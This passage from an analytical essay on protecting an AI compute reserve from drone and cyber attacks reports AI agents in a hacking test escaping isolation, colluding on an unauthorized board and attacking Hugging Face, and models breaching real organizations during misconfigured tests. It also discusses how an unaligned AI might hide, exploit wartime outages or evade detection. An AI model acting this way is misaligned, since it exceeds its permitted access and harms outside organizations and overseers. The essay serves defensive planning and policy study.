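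The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* and Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* describe the Yandex sites. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) describes the Sberbank site. The table gives each site's size in megawatts of electrical power, where public.

| Site and date | Size | Reported effect |
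|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo, October 8 | Designed for tens of thousands of servers; two supercomputers | Fire; the whole site stopped and one cloud zone became unavailable |
| Yandex, Kaluga, October 9 | Up to 49 megawatts | Several modules stopped working |
| Yandex, Vladimir, October 11 | About 40 to 50 megawatts; one supercomputer | The whole site stopped, disrupting more than 80 services |
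| Sberbank, Balakovo, October 14 | 55,000 square meters, unfinished | Extent of damage not public; the bank reported no disruption |

The drones may not have been aimed at Yandex every time. Its Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which was the target. But two more strikes on Yandex within three days make a deliberate campaign likely. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir attack, but enough got through to stop the data center there and damage nearby electrical substations.

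Yandex has not published the number of servers it lost. All three of its supercomputers, which had trained its AI models, including the language model YandexGPT, were in the sites that Ukraine hit. An early report, UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, cited a specialist who said that machines of this size would be extremely difficult to restore, because money could not make up for the shortage of chips. But on October 26 Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports. If the company's claim is true, the most valuable chips survived attacks that shut down the buildings around them, but they still weren't running two weeks later.

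The move also shows that an owner with days or weeks to prepare can relocate large computers. Yandex relocated the three machines within 18 days of the first strike. A reserve could move its hardware the same way after an attack elsewhere.

If the supercomputers had burned, Yandex would have struggled to replace them. They use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that sanctions prevent Russian companies from buying openly. IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that importers can still get such equipment through intermediaries, but at a high price and only after finding a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, according to Daily Sabah's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Experts estimated that replacing the ordinary servers and other equipment at the three sites would take about six months. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center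 for the first time* (2026) adds that this estimate assumes no further attacks.

Sberbank probably lost much less computing power. Its Balakovo site was due to receive Russia's biggest supercomputer in 2027, so the machine was almost certainly not there yet. Accounts conflict on how much else was there. EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* cites Ukrainian analysts who believe the first phase was already working, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* notes that users reported trouble with the bank's online services, including its AI model GigaChat. The bank's calm statement doesn't prove that its data centers had better protection than Yandex's, as some Russian commentators concluded, because a bank can lose an unfinished building without its customers noticing.

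The Balakovo attack illustrates the danger of a half-built site. Sberbank announced the project in 2020 and began construction in 2021, which gave Ukraine several years to learn where the site was and what it was for. Most other Russian data centers also have addresses that anyone can look up. On the day of the Sasovo strike, the Russian outlet Verstka found that Yandex had blurred satellite images of its four cloud data centers on its own maps. Nobody outside the company knows when it did so. Blurring a building on one map does little to hide it if other satellite images and old documents still show it.

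### Copies, buildings and spare capacity

Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). This took 18 days from the last strike, and the damaged sites still needed months of work. On November 10 the company reported that engineers had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84% could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, while customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

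Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so the lost data took up about as much space as 50,000 such models. Keeping copies of a reserve's model in several countries would therefore be cheap. The strikes suggest that copies made beforehand would also protect the model from drone attacks.

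The small Ukrainian hosting firm MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center to a Russian strike on September 23, while its employees were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the firm had already reserved enough computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). MiroHost had set aside machines as well as copies of its data, which makes this the closest case in 2026 to a reserve in the sense used here, although websites need far less specialized hardware than advanced AI does.

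Russian companies had less spare capacity to fall back on. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites industry estimates that customers already occupied nearly 90% of the country's cloud resources, and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity. The Vladimir site alone is roughly that size. If a country uses 90% of its capacity, an attack that destroys more than 10% of the total leaves too little for the existing work, even if every file has a backup. Companies have begun looking for space in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

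In response, President Putin decreed that private data centers must set aside 10% of their capacity as a reserve for Russian information services. Owners may keep using this capacity until a government body asks for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over. This costs much less than building empty data centers. But the reserved machines are in the same buildings as the others, so if drones destroyed half of Russia's data centers, they would on average destroy half of the reserve too. The scheme could help after the loss of a few sites but would not protect against an attack on most of them.

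Cloud companies sell fairly interchangeable computing, which made recovery easier. A customer could restart a website in Frankfurt that had run in Dubai the day before. An AI reserve would be harder to move because it needs specialized chips. The Yandex strikes interrupted access to YandexGPT and the company's speech and image recognition. At least some copies of those models presumably survived, but they had nowhere to run, so the people who relied on them could not use them until the service came back.

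These attacks also suggest that states might attack a reserve. Russia's Defense Ministry justified its strikes by claiming that Ukraine's armed forces used the data centers. In the most recent case, on the night of December 2, it said that its drones had hit a site in Dnipro that helped the Ukrainian military process satellite images and other intelligence. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) had no details of the damage. Nobody has independently confirmed the military role of every site on the ministry's list, but the claim alone was enough to make them targets. If a government let its army use an AI reserve's computers, other states would have the same reason to attack the reserve, long before any unaligned AI did. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Iran has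 threatened more data centers in the Gulf if fighting resumes, including a vast AI campus whose plans the Emirates are now reviewing.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. These agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from each other and the outside world. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

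Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. It took that long even though OpenAI was running the agents and had better access to their records than anyone else. In nine days, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete about 14 median-length runs against AISI's hardest simulated network, one after another.

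This delay would be a problem for a reserve meant to punish an attacker. OpenAI had a fairly easy case because it could match the attack to agents on its own computers. If an unaligned AI ran on stolen machines and left false evidence, investigators might need months to identify it, or might never do so.

METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was being scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. They were pursuing an assigned task too far, and no published finding suggests that they meant to weaken human control. Even so, 700 of the 1,200 agents joined. If each had a 1% chance of joining, independently of the others, about 12 would have joined. The difference suggests that the agents influenced each other, or that similar models made similar choices in the same situation. Either explanation is bad news for a reserve that runs many copies of one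 model.

The other 500 agents apparently did not take part, so even closely related agents don't always act alike. A reserve could therefore have some copies watch the others and report to people. The watchers would need a channel to people that the other copies couldn't use or interfere with. It might also be wise to limit messages between copies at different sites. The copies could then help each other less during an attack, but one that began to misbehave would find it harder to recruit the rest.

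OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. A company can do this when the models run on its own computers, but OpenAI couldn't have paused copies that had escaped to other people's machines. Nobody has reported that any escaped. If people responded to an incident by switching off every copy of a suspect model, they would also disable any reserve that used it, without an attacker having to do anything.

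### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organizations. *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally breached three organizations during security tests that the testers had misconfigured. The incidents went back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

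Three to four months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Anthropic may have detected the breach sooner, so this is an upper limit on the time to detection. If detection took nearly that long, an AI with hostile aims could have broken into many more systems in the meantime. Anthropic later halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These numbers come from Anthropic, whereas METR examined the Hugging Face attack independently.

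Mythos 5's package ran on fifteen systems, far fewer than the many thousands that some criminal software attacks have reached. The incident matters mainly because these were real computers that belonged to other people, whereas AISI's tests of supply-chain attacks were all simulated. But the package reached those computers through a mistake in a test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model would attempt such an attack in ordinary use.

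The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches both began during tests of whether a model had dangerous skills. People who want to put a model into a reserve would have to run similar tests first. To learn whether it can defend a network, they have to give it networks to defend and attackers to study, and a wrong setting may connect the test to real systems. Testing on computers with no outside connection would be safer but would reveal less about how the model handles a live network.

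### Both kinds of attack at once

None of these attackers was trying to disarm humanity, and none came close to being able to do so. Iran and Ukraine used conventional weapons to hurt an enemy state. The Gulf strikes disabled two of Amazon's 39 regions, and customers could still move to the other 37. Each region has at least three zones, so AWS has at least 117 in total. If losing two zones would bring down any region, as it did in Bahrain, an attacker would have to disable at least 78 zones to stop AWS alone. No state has attempted anything on that scale with conventional weapons, and other companies also have large networks.

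Software attacks can cross borders much more easily, but the agents in July reached only a handful of organizations. Nobody has reported an attack that combined intruders and drones. Such an attack could defeat the backup method that saved most of the data in 2026. Suppose that 97 of every 100 files have a second copy in one backup system, and that drones destroy all the originals. People lose three files in 100. If an intruder also has a 50% chance of erasing the backup system beforehand, the expected loss rises to about 52 in 100. Keeping another copy of the same 97 files on disconnected disks, which the intruder has an independent 5% chance of reaching first, lowers the expected loss to about five.

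Even without drones of its own, an unaligned AI could wait for a war between states to destroy part of the world's computing power and then attack the networks that had taken over the work. People might blame the war for the failures that followed. When the Sasovo site went down, Yandex at first reported only an incident and a problem with the power supply, and customers could not tell what had caused it. The surviving data centers would also be full, so their operators would be reluctant to disconnect anything for an inspection.

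Drones can't capture chips for the attacker's own use, as an intruder might. The worst damage in 2026 came from fire and explosives, so the year's events provide little evidence about how people would recover if someone else took control of their data centers and kept them running.

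## Engineering and cost: hardening, dispersing and hiding compute

The customers who recovered best from the attacks of 2026 had copies of their files and other machines to run them on. Because an advanced AI is very cheap to copy but needs very expensive machines to run, nearly all the cost of a reserve comes from being able to run the model after an attack.

### Storing a model and running it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, or about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection typical of many homes. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports estimates from the research firm Bernstein, puts two petabytes of storage at around $20,000, or about $10 per terabyte. At that price, storing 1,000 copies of the model would cost about $10,000, excluding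 the cost of guarding them.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of it, so the weights alone fill 13 chips, and using 16 leaves some memory for the computation. At the prices used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), 16 H100s with their servers and network equipment cost about $800,000. A running copy therefore costs about 80,000 times as much as a stored one. It would also draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 American homes.

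A government could put 100 of these small installations in 100 places for about $80 million. That might be enough for a reserve that only had to help engineers restart a power grid. One that had to defend thousands of networks at once, or train a new model, would need a large data center or many medium-sized ones.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the AI trends research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a large data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Servers and other computing hardware account for $30 billion, and the building, land, labor, power and cooling equipment for the other $14 billion. Some relatively cheap components take a long time to replace. Bernstein attributes only about 5% of the cost to transformers, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that large ones now take more than two years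 on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. At that share of the cost, a spare set for a $3 billion site would cost about $150 million. Wohlstetter's team likewise recommended stocking spare parts for bombers.

Chips also fail, though slowly enough that a reserve could manage without new ones for a while. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, as Rahman notes, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. A reserve with the same failure rate and no way to make repairs would lose about 1.5% of its chips in a month and 16% in a year. Fuel would run out much sooner. Generating 100 megawatts with diesel burns roughly 25,000 liters an hour, or about 20 tanker trucks a day.

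### Hardening a site

The United Arab Emirates is working out how to protect one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The original plan was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project will probably become a network of data centers across the country, some underground. Officials are considering putting facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming.

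Reuters could not determine how close the Emirates were to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the project's cost and schedule. Its six sources spoke anonymously, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will probably stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. The cluster costs $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026.

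At that price, a 100-megawatt reserve would cost $3 billion before any hardening. The table adds two assumed premiums, which were chosen to show a range and do not come from any builder's estimate.

| Assumed hardening premium | Cost of 100 megawatts | What the extra money could buy instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | |
| 20% | $3.6 billion | 20 more megawatts without hardening |
| 100% | $6.0 billion | A second 100-megawatt site without hardening |

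Even the lower premium would pay for a lot of construction, because hardening changes the building, power and cooling much more than it changes the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of a data center's capital cost, while Epoch AI's figures imply 68%. Doubling the price of everything else would raise the total by 20% to 32%. To double the total, a builder would have to spend four to six times the usual amount on everything else.

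Money spent on hardening could also buy more sites. If an ordinary site has a 28% chance of surviving, as in the earlier example, hardening that adds 20% to the cost of a site is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to at least 34%. Hardening that doubles the cost must raise it to at least 56%. Below those figures, spending the same money on ordinary sites would leave more capacity working on average. Wohlstetter's team applied the same test when it compared the cost per surviving bomber.

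A data center buried deeper still needs cooling. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius requires pumping about 2.4 metric tons of water per second. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have built data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves, but a 100-megawatt site would still need large pipes and coolers at or near the surface. An attacker that couldn't break through the rock could destroy the coolers, forcing the chips to shut down within minutes. The builder would therefore have to bury, duplicate or scatter the cooling equipment too.

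Air defense is expensive for a single site. A new Patriot missile battery is commonly estimated to cost about $1 billion, a third of the price of the 100-megawatt reserve. One battery could protect several data centers if they were close together, but the Emirates plan to spread theirs out. Shorter-range defenses against drones cost less and might suit scattered sites better.

Insurance premiums give a rough idea of how the market prices the danger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover. At that rate, fully insuring a $3 billion site would cost $150 million. For their own wartime scenarios, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much lower annual premiums of 0.5% or 1% of capital costs, and a 10% or 20% rise in construction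 costs other than computing equipment. That rise comes from disrupted shipping, so hardening would cost extra. Private insurance is also awkward for a secret reserve, because an insurer would want to know where the site was and how well it was protected.

### Spreading the work over many sites

Running a model across many sites is fairly easy. Each copy can work on its own tasks, so the sites need to exchange very little, and if an attack destroys three of ten, the other seven can keep running. Training across sites is harder because the copies have to keep combining what they learn.

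Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways to train AI across many sites. In distributed training, one organization coordinates all the sites, as with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and no central body controls them. Kryś and colleagues note that a fully decentralized network might have no off switch, so it wouldn't suit AI that has to remain under human control.

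Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one organization could use 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States to train a single model. Each site would process part of a batch of text and calculate how the weights should change. The sites would pass these results around a ring of cables, combine them and all make the same change. Training would take about 1.8 million of these rounds in 100 days, which leaves 4.8 seconds per round.

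Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second per round for exchanging data, so that waiting adds no more than 5% to the training time. A signal crosses the network's 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds, so distance causes little delay. The amount of data is a much bigger problem. The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, so each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

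Even this network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. Training would take at most five extra days. The main drawbacks are practical, such as the need for permits in many states, local shortages of skilled workers, and more connections that can fail.

The design uses 23 sites to overcome a shortage of electricity in any one place, and it would protect a reserve less well than one might expect from 23 sites. Each site would draw 300 to 800 megawatts and be easy to find. Training in a ring needs every site and every link, so an attacker who cut one cable could stop it until engineers rerouted the traffic. The sites could still run finished models on their own. A smaller reserve that only had to run models could use much cheaper cable. Digging 1,000 kilometers of private trench between its sites would cost $53 million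 at the design's installation price of about $53,000 a kilometer, less than 2% of the $3 billion for 100 megawatts.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Smaller sites are easier to hide but usually have slower connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years if sites with typical home upload speeds exchanged their results after every batch. DiLoCo, a method developed by researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids much of this delay by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps between exchanges. In the INTELLECT-1 training run, the sites trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

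The method loses some efficiency because the copies drift apart. Training is like walking downhill in fog toward the lowest point. If two copies go down neighboring valleys, averaging their positions may put the combined model on the hill between them. The efficiency loss grows with the number of copies but is smaller for larger models.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated this kind of training with connections of 100 megabits a second. Each site had at most the computing power of about 16 H100s, and training could last up to two years. The table gives the cheapest arrangements. Training size is in FLOP, the number of individual calculations, and efficiency is the share of those calculations that a single site would have needed to get the same result.

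| Training size | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101 | 26% | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 15% | $441 million |
| GPT-5, about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,880 | 42% | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, dispersed hardware costs about three times as much as hardware in one place, and costs rise faster above that size. Efficiency appears to recover in the last two rows because the sites work in pairs, with each pair holding one copy of the model. But this measure counts only the calculations the chips carry out, not the time they spend waiting for data. The 2,880 sites have about 46,000 H100s in total. In a single building, running at 30% of their top speed, those chips could do the same training in about four weeks instead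 of two years.

The models would also be worse than the amount of training compute suggests. Each small site has limited memory, so developers would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as a well-designed one trained with about a fifth as many calculations. This matters less if the owner wants a small model that is cheap to run, as many developers do.

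These results go far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then extended them to up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest case in the table. Covenant-72B did better than the simulator predicted in some ways, including how far it could compress its updates. Other assumptions, such as unlimited fresh training text and sites that all finish at the same time, favor the builder.

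Epoch AI was more doubtful in December 2025. The largest training runs over the internet had by then used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and if the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as many calculations as one site. Rahman gets a similar efficiency loss with only 625 sites. Epoch AI's main doubt was whether volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A government buying its own chips wouldn't have that problem, but it would have to hide the purchases.

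An attacker might also slow the connections between sites by cutting cables or flooding networks. A reserve that relied on training over the internet could then become useless even if all its sites survived. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a 10²⁵ run costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, about $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10.

Some later stages of training are much easier to disperse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score best. Scattered sites can make the attempts with a slightly old version of the model while a central site updates the weights. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2 that used more than 800 machines this way. The machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues mention tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse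 than the one it started from, for unclear reasons.

Dispersed training might let a reserve model learn about an attacker's techniques during a conflict. But each round changes the weights, so people would no longer be running the model they had checked and would have to test the new version under pressure. Dispersed training therefore seems more useful for preparing a reserve in peacetime than for changing it during an attack.

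### What gives a hidden site away

Studies of how to enforce AI treaties are the most useful guide to hiding a reserve, because they examine how inspectors could catch a developer who secretly broke the rules. An unaligned AI wouldn't have an inspector's legal powers, but it might be able to read electricity records, shipping data and private messages.

The location and capacity of large computing sites are very hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates capacity by measuring cooling equipment in satellite images and comparing the result with permits and company statements. For the largest sites, it expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters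 that the location, which had not been public, was correct.

Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centers covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, because it concentrates on the largest ones. The other 74% equaled about 15 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's projection for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE implies that 100 megawatts of similar chips would equal about 125,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world's total then. If those 100 megawatts were split among twenty 5-megawatt sites, the sites could look like ordinary commercial data centers, and an attacker that saw every building still wouldn't know which ones belonged to the reserve.

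The table sets out the main signs of a 100-megawatt reserve and what its owner could do about them.

| Sign | What it reveals | Possible response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | 100 megawatts is about the demand of 80,000 households | Split it among many sites or generate power on site | More sites to guard, or regular fuel deliveries |
| Heat and cooling | The site's location and approximate capacity | Use smaller sites or existing industrial buildings | Less room for expansion |
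| Construction | The site's purpose, often a year or more before it opens | Rent space in existing data centers | Landlords and other tenants nearby |
| Chip purchases | The quantity, the buyer and perhaps the address | Buy through a company that already uses many chips | The seller's records remain |
| Network traffic | Which sites exchange data | Encrypt it, delay it and vary its volume | Slower cooperation between sites |
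| Staff | Everything they know | Hire fewer people and tell each one less | Slower repairs and weaker oversight |

Network traffic may be the easiest of these to disguise. The kind of training Rahman simulates can work with less than 40 megabits a second at each site, below the average speed of an American home connection. The sites can also send encrypted data at irregular intervals. Rahman therefore rates traffic monitoring as very weak against both companies and states.

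Purchases and workers are harder to hide. Rahman expects investigators to notice private buyers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, and recommends rewards for whistleblowers because a scattered operation needs many more workers than a single cluster. Such rewards would probably work well against companies but poorly against states, which is encouraging for a government that wants to hide a reserve. However, an unaligned AI with money could also offer rewards anonymously.

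Small sites are safer individually, but there are more of them to find. If each of 34 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery per year, the annual chance that someone found at least one would be about 50%. Rahman points out that inspecting a single site could yield evidence of the whole operation. The owner could limit the risk to the other sites by using different suppliers and staff at each one, and by keeping no record at any site of where the others are.

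Measures for finding an unaligned AI could also expose the reserve. One proposal is a registry of all advanced chips, with built-in location checks. Each chip would answer signals from servers at known locations, and because signals can't travel faster than light, the response time would show the chip's maximum possible distance from each server. This would make it much harder for an unaligned AI to gather chips in secret. But if the registry included the reserve's chips, anyone who stole it would know where to attack. If a government left them out, an unaligned AI might try to exploit the same exemption. Most chips already in use lack the features needed for location checks, so a reserve built from older hardware would be less exposed, but an unaligned AI using such hardware would also be harder to find.

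A treaty might also let foreign inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia agreed to do at their nuclear facilities. A government couldn't accept such visits and keep a secret reserve unless it made special arrangements for those sites.

### Paying for chips that wait

A data center costs money even when idle. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical 1-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including a yearly share of the purchase price. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $850 million a year. An earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with older servers gave $10.8 million per megawatt, so a small site might cost somewhat more.

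Switching off all the equipment would save very little. Based on Epoch AI's figures for electricity prices and use, 100 megawatts of computing equipment uses about $59 million of power a year, or 7% of the total annual cost. Most of the cost comes from the chips, which lose value whether or not they are running. The annual cost would fall to about $700 million if the equipment lasted seven years, and rise to $1.3 billion if the owner had to replace it after three.

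A company that already owned the chips would instead measure the cost of idleness by the revenue it gave up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site can bring in nearly $200 million a month at current prices, so leaving it idle for a year would mean giving up as much as $2.4 billion. They consider their revenue estimates much less certain than their cost estimates, and income would fall as newer chips appeared. Adding this lost revenue to the $850 million would count much of the same loss twice.

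Renting the same capacity could therefore cost a government much more than owning it, perhaps nearly three times as much each year before bulk discounts. Renting would avoid some of the signs of construction and purchases, and would let the government move between landlords. That might be worth the price for a small part of the reserve, but the landlord could cancel the contract or sell the data center, and would know more about the site than an outsider.

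Using the reserve for ordinary work could recover most of its cost or make a profit. If a 100-megawatt site earned half the market rate, it would bring in about $1.2 billion in its first year, more than the $850 million it would cost to own and run. Regular use would also reveal faulty equipment and keep the staff in practice. Russia's order on reserved data center capacity is based on the same idea.

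Customers need access, though, and an attacker can exploit it. A customer's program might leave malware on the machines or collect information about the site. Customers would also notice if their work suddenly stopped. The staff could erase everything before loading the reserve's model, but malware hidden in a chip's built-in software might survive. They would also have to work quickly, perhaps while the network was already under attack.

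Work that needs no outside connection would be safer. A government could use the chips for weather research, drug discovery or classified simulations, with staff carrying data in and results out on disks. Someone would have to check the disks for malware. A government could also rent out 80% of the chips and keep 20% permanently separate. At the 100-megawatt site, 20 megawatts of chips would then be ready at once, and the other 80 could join later if people could clean them in time. At half the market rate, the rented chips would bring in about $960 million in the first year, enough to cover the whole site's cost if the revenue estimate is right.

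### How quickly a fixed reserve falls behind

A 100-megawatt reserve would be large by today's standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site it tracks, Amazon's New Carlisle data center for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November. The reserve would be about a tenth of that size, but it would soon be smaller relative to the largest sites.

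ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so computing power multiplied by about 2.5 a year. A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on record-holding sites from August 2024 to mid-2026, puts the multiple at 3.3. It rests on only ten observations, and when the researchers varied their data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. The table shows what happens to a reserve that starts with 10% of the leading site's computing power and never grows.

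| Yearly growth of the leading site | Reserve's share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| 2.5 times | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 3.3 times | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 5.1 times | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The decline may be uneven. Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more computing power than Colossus 2, a site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, until the second half of 2027. Much larger sites should follow soon afterwards. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a reserve with 125,000 would have 11% as much. If Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million at the start of 2028, as Epoch AI projects, the same reserve would have 3.4% as much as Hyperion. Builders often miss such dates, and a delay would slightly postpone that drop.

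Keeping the share at 10% would soon become very expensive. Suppose the leading site grows 3.3 times a year and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, the rate Rahman uses for recent AI chips. After spending the first $3 billion, the owner would need to spend another $5 billion after one year and $12 billion after two, for a total of about $20 billion. If the owner spent only $3 billion each time, the reserve's share would fall to just under 4% after two years. These figures assume that the whole site gets cheaper at the same rate as computing power, which is optimistic for concrete and electrical transformers.

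How much the decline matters depends on the reserve's job. Its share of computing power may decide the outcome if it has to find software flaws before an unaligned AI does, but helping engineers repair a power grid doesn't become harder because someone else has built a larger data center. Rahman uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. A reserve with old chips could therefore train better models over time if people kept giving it new methods, although its opponents could use those methods too.

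Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that countries can't stockpile AI capabilities, because models need frequent updates to stay competitive. They mean states that rely on foreign providers, but the point applies to any sealed reserve. In their model of a data center, the chips are replaced every four years. At that rate, a 100-megawatt reserve with about 37,000 modern chips would need more than 9,000 new ones a year on average, and more if it tried to keep its share of total compute. Each delivery would give an attacker another chance to trace the shipment to the site or tamper with the chips on the way.
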